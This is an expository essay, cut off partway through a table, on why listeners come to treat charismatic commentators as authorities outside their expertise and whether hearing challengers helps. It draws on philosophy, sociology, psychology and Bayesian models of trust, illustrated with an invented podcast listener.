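# Why audiences treat charismatic commentators as authorities, and whether regularly hearing challengers corrects it

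## What it means to treat a commentator as an authority

A commentator is someone with a public following who interprets events or ideas, such as a podcaster, newspaper columnist, online creator or public intellectual. People often follow the same few commentators for years, and many come to take a favourite's word on subjects far from the one that first drew them in. The usual advice against this habit is to listen regularly to people who think the opposite. Philosophers, sociologists and psychologists have each studied parts of the habit, and researchers have also studied the advice.

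Joan, an invented listener, plays an economics podcast on her hour-long drive to work. The host used to be an economist at a bank. In her first year of listening, he said that inflation would last longer than the central bank expected, and it did. Joan could not check his reasoning, but she took the result as a sign that he knew his subject. In her third year, he says in an episode on medicine that a common heart drug does nothing for most of the people who take it, and a month later he explains how a war abroad will end. The medical episode raises Joan's credence in the claim about the drug, meaning the probability she gives it of being true, from 0.3 to 0.7, though she has read no trial of the drug and the host has never treated a patient.

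The host has become an epistemic authority for Joan, meaning a person whose word she takes as a reason to believe something without checking it herself ("epistemic" means related to knowledge). Joan then shows deference, which means she adopts a belief because an epistemic authority holds it. Neither term implies a mistake, and Joan's doctor is an epistemic authority for her in the same sense.

### Why most beliefs rest on trust

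The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that "think for yourself", which we might want to tell Joan, is hopeless as general advice. He believed things without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one such belief, but not for all of them.

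Hardwig explained why these beliefs can still be rational. Suppose A has evidence for a proposition and B has none. If B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe the proposition, then B has good reasons to believe it too. B's reasons support the view that A has carried out the necessary inquiry, but they add nothing to the case for the proposition itself. A chain of people relying on one another must therefore end with somebody who holds the actual evidence. Hardwig conceded that other philosophers might want to call B's reasons evidence as well, but held that most of his argument survives as long as B's reasons depend on A's.

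B may lack the training to do the inquiry, to judge its quality or even to follow it. Hardwig, who had struggled with first-year calculus, doubted that he could ever obtain the evidence for relativity. Experts also depend on others within their own fields. One of Hardwig's examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, based on 47 events selected from some 300,000. None of them could have done the experiment alone, and many would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Someone who refused to rely on others at all would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than someone who accepted such reliance.

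Joan's mistake is in where she places her trust, not in trusting at all. Hardwig's argument covers an expert only "in matters in which the expert is expert", and he defined an expert as someone who has made a sustained and systematic inquiry into the question, whether or not their view is true. Joan's reasons for trusting the host on inflation are thin (an old job and one good forecast), but they are some evidence that he has studied inflation. She has no comparable reason to think he has studied heart drugs. Hardwig distinguished merely believing that A has good reasons from having some reason to believe it, and both from having good reasons to believe it. Joan has some reason to believe that the host has good reasons for his views on economics, but she merely believes it about his views on medicine.

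Commentators often work as go-betweens, and Hardwig allowed for longer chains, in which B trusts C's judgement that A knows. If the host spent a month talking to cardiologists, Joan might reasonably rely on his report of what they told him. But she would then be relying on his skill at finding good cardiologists and reporting their views fairly, and a correct call on inflation is weak evidence of that skill.

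Hardwig thought a layperson's questions would expose the more obvious quacks but few others, since confirming a suspicion about a doctor generally takes a doctor's knowledge. She could ask other experts, which would refine her dependence on experts but not end it. He also accepted that a layperson could refuse to defer because the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is bowing to pressure from colleagues. These grounds matter more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, who can test the arguments directly. A listener could raise the first objection against a host who earns his living from his audience's loyalty.

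Hardwig's position raises a problem for the advice to hear the other side. He held that when experts disagree and nobody can rank them, a layperson has no method for deciding and should either suspend belief or admit that the choice has no rational basis. If Joan listens to the host one week and to a cardiologist who contradicts him the next, she will know that there is a dispute but may be no better able to settle it on the merits. The cardiologist's training would still give her a reason to prefer the cardiologist's view.

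### Charisma and the feeling of acquaintance

Joan is drawn to the host partly for reasons unrelated to inquiry, including charisma. Charisma is the power to win belief or loyalty through manner, imagery and expressed conviction, apart from the evidence offered. The sociologist Max Weber brought the word into social science from early Christian writing, where it meant a gift of grace. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) used it for a quality that leads others to treat a person as exceptional and follow them as a leader. He contrasted charismatic authority with traditional authority, based on old custom, and legal authority, based on rules.

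The contrast with legal authority helps to explain how the host got from inflation to heart drugs. People obey an official only within the scope of the office, whereas followers obey a charismatic leader out of personal trust, which extends as far as their belief in the leader's charisma. A central bank governor speaks on interest rates with the authority of a post that doesn't cover medicine. The podcast host has no post to limit the subjects on which his followers trust him.

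Applying Weber to podcasts stretches his concept of authority. He was writing about obedience to commands, and he expressly declined to count influence gained through skill in discussion as "authority". But his charismatic types included the intellectual carried away by his own success with crowds, such as Kurt Eisner, the socialist who led the Bavarian revolution of 1918. Weber put prophets, war heroes and possible swindlers in the same category because he cared how followers regarded them, not whether their gift was real. *Charisma disenchanted* (2013), a close reading of Weber and his critics, builds on this and argues that charismatic authority owes more to followers' recognition than to the leader's magnetism. The definition given above puts more weight on the speaker, which suits experimenters because they can vary a speaker's manner.

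Weber expected charisma to fade if the leader failed for long, especially if the followers stopped benefiting. This check is weak for a commentator, because a wrong forecast about a distant war doesn't harm Joan, and she may not notice the mistake.

Joan also feels that she knows the host. Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl described this feeling in *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction*, a 1956 article about radio, television and film performers. They wrote that performers take great pains to create an "illusion of intimacy", and called the result a para-social relationship. The term now means a one-sided feeling of knowing a media figure personally. Reagle reproduces the article's central passages in *Parasocial relationships, ‘stans’, and ‘try guys’*.

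*Parasoziale Interaktion* (Hippel, 2003), a German-language review of the theory, describes the special role their explanation gives to direct address. Television shows the looks and behaviour people ordinarily go by when they meet someone. A host who speaks straight to the audience also seems to adjust what he does to the response he supposes he is getting. The more he seems to do this, the more the audience tends to respond that way, if only in imagination. The viewer then takes part in something like a conversation instead of only watching. The host of the podcast Joan listens to says he knows what she is thinking, pauses, and answers the objection, which she has thought of by then.

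In Horton and Wohl's terms, the relationship lacks reciprocity. Joan can switch off whenever she likes, but she cannot change the relationship, and the host has to guess at her reactions. This affects trust because Joan feels as close to the host as she would to a friend, but the host, unlike a friend, will never have to face her after misleading her.

Some experimental evidence supports a role for direct address. *The Differential Effects of Direct Address on Parasocial Experience and Identification* compared viewers of clips from the television drama *House of Cards* with and without a character speaking to the camera. The prediction was that direct address would strengthen viewers' sense of interacting with the character but would not change their identification, the merging of their own identity with the character's. The results supported a distinction between the two. Because the experiment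 concerned feelings about a fictional character, it does not show whether direct address would make viewers believe more of what a real speaker told them.

Hippel cautions that Horton and Wohl regarded parasocial relationships as a normal supplement to ordinary ones, and that later writers generalized from an extreme case when they treated them as a substitute for lonely people's missing relationships. Hippel also doubts the questionnaires used to measure parasocial relationships. One widely used set includes the item "I would like to meet my favorite newscaster in person", which in Hippel's view measures a wish for real contact, so a high score may partly reflect being a fan.

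### Confirmation bias

Joan's host also tells her things she already half believed. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember information in ways that favour what one already believes. In the review *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson (1998) stressed that people usually do this without noticing, unlike a lawyer who builds a one-sided case on purpose. Nickerson's formal definition mentions only seeking and interpreting, but the review also covers evidence of biased memory, and later definitions, such as the one in FORRT's glossary entry *Confirmation bias*, include memory explicitly.

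In biased search, a person who suspects an illness looks for small bodily signals that most people ignore, and finds symptoms. In biased interpretation, supporters of rival teams watch the same match and describe it very differently. In biased memory, a horoscope reader remembers the prediction that came true and forgets the others. The psychologist Deanna Kuhn found something similar in the laboratory when she asked children and young adults to recall a theory and the evidence they had seen. They tended to remember the two as fitting together better than they had. Joan shows all three biases with the host. She plays the episodes whose titles appeal to her, a preference for agreeable material that is called selective exposure and has been studied in its own experiments. She hears a vague remark as a successful forecast, and she remembers the inflation call but not the predicted recession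 that never came.

The bias also appears where people have no stake at all, so affection for the host can't fully explain it. The psychologist Peter Wason showed participants the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triplets. Many guessed "successive even numbers" and proposed only triplets of that kind. They were told yes every time, so they never learned that the rule was broader, such as any numbers in increasing order. The psychologist N. E. Wetherick objected that you can't tell from a triplet why someone chose it, since a person proposing 3, 5, 7 might be trying to rule out even numbers. After reexamining his data and running more experiments, Wason concluded that some participants understood the idea of trying to refute a guess but many did not.

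Nickerson's remedy for the error is to compare how probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. The observation supports the hypothesis only if the first probability is higher, and the ratio of the first to the second, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the support is. If a competent economist would have made the right inflation call with probability 0.8 and a guesser with probability 0.5, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, so the call is modest evidence that the host is competent. If the host sounds equally sure whether or not he knows what he is talking about, the ratio for his tone of voice is 1, and his tone should not affect Joan's judgment of his competence. According to Nickerson, people who trust psychics tend to consider only how probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true.

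Two other findings in the review bear on challengers, meaning people or sources that reject one's belief and argue against it. Many people in one study rated one-sided arguments above two-sided ones, so a host who presents the other side fairly may lose credibility with his audience. But participants who had offered few reasons against their own position could produce them when an experimenter explicitly asked, so they had the ability and had not been using it.

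### Two questions and the evidence that bears on them

The first question is whether trust in favoured commentators exceeds their reliability. If Joan gives each of the host's claims a credence of 0.7, her trust is about right if seven in ten prove true, but 0.2 too high if only five do. The answer may differ by subject, so her trust could be about right on inflation and badly wrong on medicine.

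The second is whether regular contact with challengers helps, which can mean several things. Joan might end up with more accurate beliefs, merely less confidence in the ones she has, or a kinder opinion of the people who disagree with her. These need not go together, since a skilful opponent could talk her out of something true.

No single kind of evidence answers either question. Arguments and formal models work out what would follow if listeners reasoned in a stated way, but they don't show whether real listeners do. Controlled experiments can establish causes because they randomly assign what people hear, but they usually last minutes and use a stranger's voice, while Joan has heard the same voice for three years. Surveys can estimate how many people are in something like her position, though a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether people agree with a commentator because they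 listen or listen because they already agree. Records of commentators' past predictions measure accuracy directly, but only for the minority of claims definite enough to score. Field experiments change what people follow or watch in their ordinary lives, and their results hold for the sort of person who agrees to take part. Individual cases can show in detail how someone came to doubt a belief, but not how often that happens.

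Experimenters usually report their results as an effect size (written d, or given in standard deviations), which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If people's trust in a host, on a scale from 0 to 100, typically varies by about 20 points around the average, then a message that lowers it by 4 points has an effect size of 0.2, and one that lowers it by 10 points has an effect size of 0.5. Judging whether the lower trust is closer to what the host deserves requires a record of his accuracy.

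## Arguments and models of how trust in a commentator grows

### Choosing between rival experts

Suppose a cardiologist on another programme contradicts the host about the heart drug. Joan now has to decide which of two supposed experts to believe on a question she can't judge herself. The philosopher Alvin Goldman called this the novice/2-expert problem. Hardwig had called a layperson's reliance on an expert blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. In *Experts* (2001), Goldman replied that a layperson could lack both speakers' reasons and still have grounds for thinking that one speaker's reasons were better.

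Goldman defined an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions in it. A reputational expert is someone many people believe is an expert, rightly or wrongly. He listed five kinds of evidence that might help a novice: the arguments on each side, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge the speakers (including credentials), interests that could distort a speaker's view, and the speakers' track records.

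Joan can't check most of the arguments, such as a claim that the main trial of the drug counted the wrong outcomes, but she can watch the dispute. If the cardiologist answers every point the host makes and the host never answers the cardiologist's, Goldman would count this "dialectical superiority" as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. He put much less weight on quick, smooth replies, because practised debaters and coached witnesses also produce them. Podcasters talk well for a living, so the host's fluency is weak evidence of medical knowledge. He also chooses which objections to answer on his own show, so Joan never sees him fail to answer one.

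Agreement is easy to overcount. Joan's brother and two of her colleagues also believe the host about the drug, but they all listen to the same podcast. Goldman worked out what their agreement is worth using the likelihood ratio. When two people, X and Y, both believe a claim, the ratio is

If X and Y both believe a claim, the likelihood ratio their beliefs provide for it is [P(X believes it, if true) / P(X believes it, if false)] × [P(Y believes it, if X does and it is true) / P(Y believes it, if X does and it is false)].

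If Y copies everything X thinks, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same holds if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right. A million such followers therefore add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. A second cardiologist who had examined the trials separately would add evidence, because that cardiologist might have caught the first one's mistake. Goldman concluded that a small group of independent experts can outweigh a larger group who copy one another.

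The cardiologist has better credentials on drugs, and the host has slightly better ones on economics. Their interests are harder to weigh. Goldman cited research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The host could fairly raise this if the cardiologist takes money from the drug's maker, but the host's own income depends on listeners who may enjoy hearing him contradict doctors.

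Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence, because anyone may later be able to check a statement that only experts can assess today. Few people could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will know. Inflation forecasts can also be checked later, when the official figures appear. The heart drug's effect is harder to check, because if it prevents heart attacks in a few of every hundred patients, no single patient can see whether it worked for her. The host has no medical track record for Joan to look up, and a yes-or-no call on inflation is much easier to get right by luck than the steps needed to land a spacecraft on the moon, one of Goldman's examples of a success that guessing can't explain.

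Goldman described his conclusion as mixed and noted that a juror cannot research the records of rival expert witnesses. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* goes further and argues that judging the speakers instead of the issue won't reliably give a novice a better-justified view.

### Experts who leave their field

In the medical episode, the host did what the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls epistemic trespassing. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) describes trespassers as people who are competent to judge in one field but pass judgement in another where they lack that competence. Its leading example is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace and then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer and colds. When medical researchers ran trials and found no such effects, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless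 science, while the makers of vitamin C tablets paid for his campaign and grew rich.

Ballantyne argued that expertise requires both enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. He thought that experts on a public stage find trespassing almost impossible to resist, because journalists ask them about everything. But he distinguished investigating a question from holding a confident opinion on it. The host could spend an episode asking cardiologists what the trials found without trespassing, but he trespassed when he announced that the drug does nothing for most patients.

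Trespassers can defend themselves by arguing that the other field has no relevant evidence, that their own field's evidence settles the matter, or that their skills carry over. The last defence is the most plausible for an economist, who has learned statistics and may be able to read a table of trial results. Ballantyne tested it against research on how well people transfer what they have learned. In one classic experiment, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than other boys when an underwater target moved to a new depth, but the old and new tasks were nearly the same. In another study, most people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare with the same underlying structure. Ballantyne added that trespassers usually have no record in the new field to show that their skills have transferred, and that even if their skills did transfer, they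 would still lack the field's evidence.

He also expected trespassers not to notice the problem, because they lack the knowledge they would need to spot their mistakes. The host may therefore sound as sure about heart drugs as he does about inflation.

Other writers think Ballantyne is too strict. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley argue that outsiders have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers allow, but they add that an outsider must have a good sense of how and to whom to defer, and must take the opinions of the field's experts very seriously. In the blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, Noahpinion objects that Ballantyne never explains who gets to assign intellectual territory to groups, and that he overlooks the good outsiders might do. These objections have some force as a defence of outsiders in general, but they don't help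 Joan much, because she needs a reason to think that this outsider got this question right. She would have one if the outsider followed Ballantyne's suggestion that a trespasser could earn a kind of right of way by having a specialist in the other field test the answer.

### How obscure speakers gain esteem

Joan could ask a doctor about the heart drug, but if the host says that money is "the memory of a debt nobody owed", she has nothing definite to ask about. In *The Guru Effect*, the anthropologist and cognitive scientist Dan Sperber (2010) tried to explain why remarks like this often raise a speaker's standing, even though people normally count obscurity as a fault. He observed that readers too often judge profound what they have failed to grasp, and looked for the cause in the psychology of trust and interpretation.

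If a stranger made the remark about money, Joan would probably ignore it. Because she trusts the host, she assumes he meant something worth working out and looks for a reading that makes the remark both true and important. She may find one and give him credit for thinking that was largely her own. If she finds none, she can conclude that the idea is too deep for her. Either way, she thinks more highly of the host and will work harder on his next obscure remark. If he had said something clear, such as "inflation will fall by June", she could have checked whether he was wrong.

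The process can then spread through a group. Joan tells a colleague that the host is profound, and the colleague listens with high expectations, interprets him generously and tells somebody else, who is then readier to admire him too. Sperber argued that a speaker's reputation in a group can grow beyond anything the speaker has earned. By Goldman's formula, if Joan hears four people praise the host and treats each as independent evidence that multiplies the odds of his being profound by 1.5, she multiplies those odds by about 5. If three of the four only took their opinion from the other one, she should multiply the odds by 1.5. Sperber proposed an explanation without measuring the effect, though psychologists have since run experiments on how people rate obscure statements.

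### How agreement raises trust

A listener may seldom find out whether a commentator was right, but she can always compare what he says with what she already thinks. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, call this belief-based learning about a source's reliability. They contrast it with outcome-based learning, in which a person compares a source's reports with what turned out to be true, as when doctors count how many women with a positive pregnancy test were in fact pregnant. In their example of belief-based learning, someone who hears a speaker say that the Earth is flat will think the claim slightly more likely than before, but will also think the speaker less reliable.

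A small calculation shows how fast trust can grow this way. Suppose the host is either reliable and right 90% of the time, or guessing and right half the time. Joan's trust, the probability she gives to his being reliable, starts at 0.50. He then asserts something she already believes with probability 0.8. A reliable host would assert it with probability (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.74, which covers the case where it is true and he is right and the case where it is false and he is wrong. A guesser would assert it with probability 0.5. The likelihood ratio is 0.74 / 0.5 = 1.48, so the odds that he is reliable move from 1:1 to 1.48:1, and Joan's trust rises to 1.48 / 2.48, or about 0.60.

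Ten independent claims of this kind multiply the odds by 1.48^10, or about 50, and bring her trust to about 0.98, though she hasn't checked any facts. For a listener who gives each claim a credence of 0.2, the ratio is 0.26 / 0.5 = 0.52.

| Listener's credence in each claim | Trust after 1 claim | After 5 claims | After 10 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
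| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.001 |

The calculation also explains the jump in Joan's credence about the heart drug. After five agreeable claims about economics, her trust is 0.88, so she expects the host to be right about 85% of the time. If she applies that figure to medicine, his assertion raises her credence in the drug claim from 0.3 to 0.71. Every step follows the rules of probability except applying the economics figure to medicine, which she has no evidence to support.

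Agreement with a host can be good evidence that the host is reliable. Suppose Joan is well calibrated, so 80% of the claims she gives a credence of 0.8 are true. A reliable host will agree with her on 74% of these claims, and a guesser on 50%. A mathematics teacher who finds that a new colleague's answers mostly match her own reasonably concludes that the colleague knows some mathematics.

But a reliable host should also disagree with Joan about a quarter of the time. If he took her side on seven questions out of ten, which is typical for a reliable host, her trust would rise only to about 0.69. A reliable host would agree with her on all ten only about 5% of the time, while a flatterer, who simply says what his audience already thinks, would do so every time. If Joan starts with even a 5% chance that he is a flatterer, and splits the rest evenly between reliable and guessing, then ten agreements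 out of ten leave her 68% sure that he is a flatterer and 32% sure that he is reliable. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) treats doubt about a source in a similar way, with a listener who follows the ordinary rules of probability but considers a wider range of explanations for what she hears.

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) models consumers who are unsure how good a news source is and who rate it more highly when its reports match what they already expect. In the model, firms slant their reports towards their customers' beliefs to build a reputation for quality, even though this can leave everyone worse off. The slant is milder when customers get independent evidence about what happened. This suggests that Joan's host has more reason to be careful about inflation than about heart drugs, because the inflation figures will be published.

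### When agreement misleads

The calculation goes wrong if Joan is badly calibrated. Suppose that only half of the claims she gives a probability of 0.8 are true. A reliable host will then agree with her half the time, as often as a guesser would, so his agreement is no evidence that he is reliable. Her trust should stay at 0.50, but she calculates 0.98. She can just as easily trust a speaker too little. If he tells her ten true things that she thinks unlikely, her trust in him falls to 0.001, and after that almost nothing he says will change her mind.

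It also goes wrong if the claims depend on one another. The host might say that the central bank was too slow, that its forecasts are poor, that its governor should resign and so on, when all ten claims rest on the idea that the bank is incompetent. If the claims are either all true or all false, they count as one agreement, and Joan's trust should be 0.60.

Joan's beliefs may also have come from the host. Suppose she has no view about a claim (credence 0.5) when he first asserts it. Her trust stays at 0.50, since she has nothing to compare the claim with, but her credence rises to 0.70. He repeats the claim a month later. If she has forgotten where she got the idea, she takes this as agreement with her own view and raises her trust to 0.57 and her credence to 0.84. A third broadcast raises them to 0.67 and 0.94. Yet the host has given her only one piece of information, which justified a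 credence of 0.70 and no change in trust.

Nobody needs a large bias for these errors to matter. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, modelled people who judge news sources against their own reasoning, which they wrongly assume to be free of political slant. In the simplest version of the model, a person's trust in a source settles at

A + (b × B) / a.

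Here A is the source's true accuracy, B is its slant, a is the accuracy of the person's own reasoning and b is the slant of that reasoning, all measured as correlations. If Joan's reasoning about politics has an accuracy of 0.2 and a slant of 0.15, her trust in a neutral source with an accuracy of 0.7 is also 0.7. Her trust in a source that leans her way, with an accuracy of 0.3 and a slant of 0.7, is 0.3 + (0.15 × 0.7) / 0.2, or about 0.83, so she prefers the much less accurate source. Her trust in an equally accurate and equally slanted source that leans the other way is about −0.23, which means that she expects the truth to be the opposite of what it reports. If her own accuracy were 0.6, her trust in the friendly source would be about 0.48.

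The division by a causes the problem, because someone who knows that her own judgement is poor doesn't expect even an excellent source to match it often, so she reads a little matching as a strong sign of accuracy. In a version where people are also unsure how good their own reasoning is, they can become overconfident in it too. Gentzkow and colleagues found that following every available source, including opposed ones, may reduce disagreement, leave it unchanged or increase it. Disagreement can increase because a person with several slanted sources can weight them to suit her own slant, when she might otherwise have settled on a neutral source. The model assumes that people are ideal statisticians in every respect except one, so it shows that a small bias can produce large disagreements, not that real ones arise this way.

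Von Sydow and colleagues simulated networks of 50 people who learned from one another and from occasional evidence about a statement that was in fact true. They used a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, in which a listener can come to treat a source as worse than chance and therefore as evidence for the opposite of what it reports. People who adjusted their trust to fit their beliefs reached the truth faster at first than people whose trust stayed fixed. But when the evidence was right only 66% of the time, the people with fixed trust later overtook them. Some of the networks in which people adjusted their trust had split into lasting camps, each treating the other's reports as evidence for its own side, even though no one in the simulation had a preference for either side.

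### Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2018) distinguished two settings that people often confuse. People in an epistemic bubble don't hear opposing voices, perhaps by accident, while people in an echo chamber may hear them but have already been taught not to trust outsiders. Nguyen argued that the two differ in origin, in how they work and in how to treat them.

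Joan would be in a bubble if her podcast app had only ever suggested shows like the host's. Her credence that the heart drug works for most patients is now 0.3. If she hears in a single conversation with a cardiologist that it does, and assumes that cardiologists are right about such things 90% of the time, her credence rises to about 0.79.

She would be in an echo chamber if the host had told her that drug companies pay cardiologists to say this. If she now thinks a cardiologist's word on the drug is no better than a coin toss, the same conversation leaves her credence at 0.3. If she thinks cardiologists are right only 40% of the time, her credence falls to about 0.22, so hearing the challenger strengthens her belief. The host can add to this effect by predicting that doctors will attack him. When they do, he seems to have made another good forecast, although they would have objected just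 as strongly if he had been wrong about the drug.

Nguyen therefore held that exposure to evidence can break a bubble but may reinforce an echo chamber. He thought that someone might have to rebuild their beliefs almost from the beginning to escape an echo chamber, and that members can reason conscientiously and still go wrong because of whom they have learned to trust. On this view, Joan needs a reason to trust cardiologists before she listens to one, and a friend in medicine might give her that reason more easily than a debate would. But discrediting a source in advance can also help people, as when a doctor tells patients to ignore sellers of sham cures.

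### The case that audiences are hard to persuade

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks accounts like these make listeners sound too gullible. In his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) and an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he argues that communication lasts only if listeners benefit from it on average, since otherwise they would evolve to stop listening. Chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to help them find something, because they live among animals they have little reason to trust. People accept far more information from one another, and Mercier holds that they can do so because they check it, using mechanisms he calls "open vigilance".

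Mercier argues that mass persuasion by politicians, advertisers or religious leaders rarely changes public opinion much, and that audiences mostly pick commentators who justify what they already think. On this view, Joan probably distrusted drug companies before she heard the medical episode, and the host gave her a reason she could repeat to friends. Mercier thinks people's main error today is rejecting accurate information, since most people who doubt vaccines have also heard the standard view. He attributes this partly to the setting. Joan can't question a podcast, so it makes sense for her to ignore much of what she disagrees with. In conversation, people can argue back, and Mercier thinks they mostly change their minds when they should. In laboratory studies, people who felt sure of a wrong answer to a logic puzzle gave it up quite easily when someone showed them a good argument.

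The interviewer objected that evolution prepared people for life among neighbours, not for strangers with research budgets and large audiences. Mercier agreed that the environment has changed but thought the damage was modest. He compared it with diet, where even most overweight people exceed their calorie needs by only about 10%. The evolutionary argument also allows for a good deal of error, because listeners need to benefit only on average. Joan could gain from trusting people about nearly everything and still be wrong about the drug.

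For both Mercier and the agreement models, a listener's existing beliefs decide whom she trusts. They differ over whether that trust then shapes her beliefs on subjects where she had no firm view. Mercier can accept that she repeats the host's claim but doubt that she believes it in the ordinary way. He points out that someone who had really caught an employer in a conspiracy would usually be frightened into silence, whereas people who announce that the CIA organised the attacks of September 11, 2001 don't act as if the agency might kill them for it. A similar test for Joan would be whether she refused the heart drug if her own doctor prescribed it. Pauling's case counts somewhat against Mercier because many people did buy the vitamin C, though tablets are cheap and carry little risk for most buyers. Field experiments have also found that commentators change some of their followers' views,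 so the dispute is largely about how much those views change and on which subjects.

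## Arguments and models for and against seeking out challengers

### Mill's reasons for hearing opponents

If Joan's trust depends so heavily on what she already believes, the obvious remedy is for her to hear people who disagree with her. The philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the best-known defence of this remedy in his essay *On Liberty* (1859). Its second chapter mainly argues against silencing people, by law or social pressure, but much of it concerns what a person gains by listening.

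Mill observed that although everyone admits to being fallible, few take precautions against being wrong about a particular opinion. Even people used to hearing some of their opinions disputed completely trust the opinions they share with everyone around them, or with people "to whom they habitually defer". Who those people are is a matter of accident. He wrote that the causes that made a man an Anglican in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. Had Joan's app recommended a different economist three years ago, she might now be equally sure of the opposite views.

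He thought human judgement deserves trust only because people can correct their mistakes, and that they need discussion as well as experience to do it, since few facts are clear without interpretation. High inflation might mean that the central bank acted too slowly or that a war raised the price of fuel, and Joan can't tell which from the figures alone. Some object that people have to act on opinions that may be wrong, so they may as well protect the ones they feel sure of. Mill replied that we may act on an opinion as if it were true because others have had every chance to refute it and have failed, and that the beliefs we have most reason to hold rest on "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded".

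On Mill's view, even if the host were right about everything, Joan would lose something by never hearing him challenged, because an undisputed truth becomes "a dead dogma", which people repeat without understanding its grounds or, eventually, its meaning. In his example, the Christians of his day sincerely accepted that the poor are blessed and that one should not judge others, but hardly one in a thousand tested his conduct against these maxims. He allowed that students can understand geometry without hearing anyone deny its theorems, because all the argument is on one side. But in politics, morals and religion, he thought three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of explaining away whatever seems to favour its rivals.

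Mill thought it even more common for two opposing opinions to each contain part of the truth. For example, educated people in the eighteenth century admired civilisation almost without reservation, until Rousseau praised the simple life. Mill judged their opinions closer to the truth overall than Rousseau's, but thought Rousseau supplied the part they had left out.

Mill argued that a listener must hear arguments from "persons who actually believe them", who defend them in earnest and do their utmost for them. Joan might feel that her host already gives her the other side, since he often begins, "Now, the doctors will tell you that...". But when a teacher summarizes an opponent's case and refutes it at the same time, the listener never feels how strong the case is. If no real opponents exist, Mill thought, she should imagine them and give them the best arguments a skilled devil's advocate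 could find. The host also has a motive to choose the weaker version of what doctors think, though Mill's argument applies even to a teacher who tries to be fair.

Mill also considered the reply that ordinary people needn't hear objections as long as some specialists can answer them. He answered that the specialists must then hear the objections in their most difficult form, and that the public needs some assurance that the specialists have answered them. This concession fits Joan's position on heart drugs quite well. She can't evaluate a trial, but she can find out whether the people she relies on regularly face critics who can evaluate one. Cardiologists face such critics at conferences and in journals, whereas the host chooses his own guests.

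In this chapter, Mill promised less to the individual listener than to society. He estimated that ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge any matter that is not self-evident. Late in the chapter he conceded that free discussion often hardens partisans and that its benefits go mostly to calmer bystanders. After three years of listening to the host, Joan may be closer to a partisan. Alsharif and Symons (2020) argue in *Open-mindedness as a Corrective Virtue* that an open mind is valuable because it can resist the bad effects of confirmation bias on reasoning and inquiry. On that account, hearing challengers helps Joan only to the extent that she weighs what they say more fairly than her bias inclines her to.

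### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good put the case for listening in mathematical form. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why a gambler betting on a horse called Eclipse should prefer a probability based on everything she knows to one based only on the fact that the champion jockey is riding, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Good answered that she can expect to do at least as well by using more evidence, so long as it costs nothing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and finds earlier versions of the idea in an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

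In symbols, the theorem is

Σₖ P(Eₖ) × maxⱼ [Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) × uᵢⱼ] ≥ maxⱼ [Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) × uᵢⱼ].

The H's are the possible states of the world, the E's are the possible results of looking at the evidence, and uᵢⱼ is the payoff from act j if state i holds. P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) is the probability of state i after seeing result k. The right-hand side is the expected payoff from choosing the best act now, and the left-hand side is the expected payoff from looking first and then choosing the best act given the result.

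The left side can't be smaller, because a person who has looked can still choose the act she would have chosen without looking. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare her to a government that wants to maximize people's total income after tax and may set a different tax regime in each American state. It can do at least as well in every state as a government that must impose one regime on the whole country, so its total can't be lower. The two sides are equal if the same act would be best whatever the evidence showed. By this measure, a conversation that could not change what Joan does has no value to her, although Mill would still count the gain in understanding.

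Suppose the host says that interest rates will keep rising, and Joan is thinking of fixing the rate on her mortgage. She gives his claim a credence of 0.8. Compared with doing nothing, fixing the rate gains her $1,000 if he is right and loses her $2,000 if he is wrong. Its expected value is therefore (0.8 × $1,000) − (0.2 × $2,000) = $400. Fixing remains the better choice as long as her credence is above two-thirds.

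Before deciding, she asks another economist to look for a flaw in the host's reasoning. This challenger finds a flaw 70% of the time if the claim is false, and raises a mistaken but convincing objection 10% of the time if it is true.

| Result | Chance of this result with the claim true | Chance of this result with the claim false | Joan's new credence | Her best act | Contribution to expected payoff |
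|---|---|---|---|---|---|
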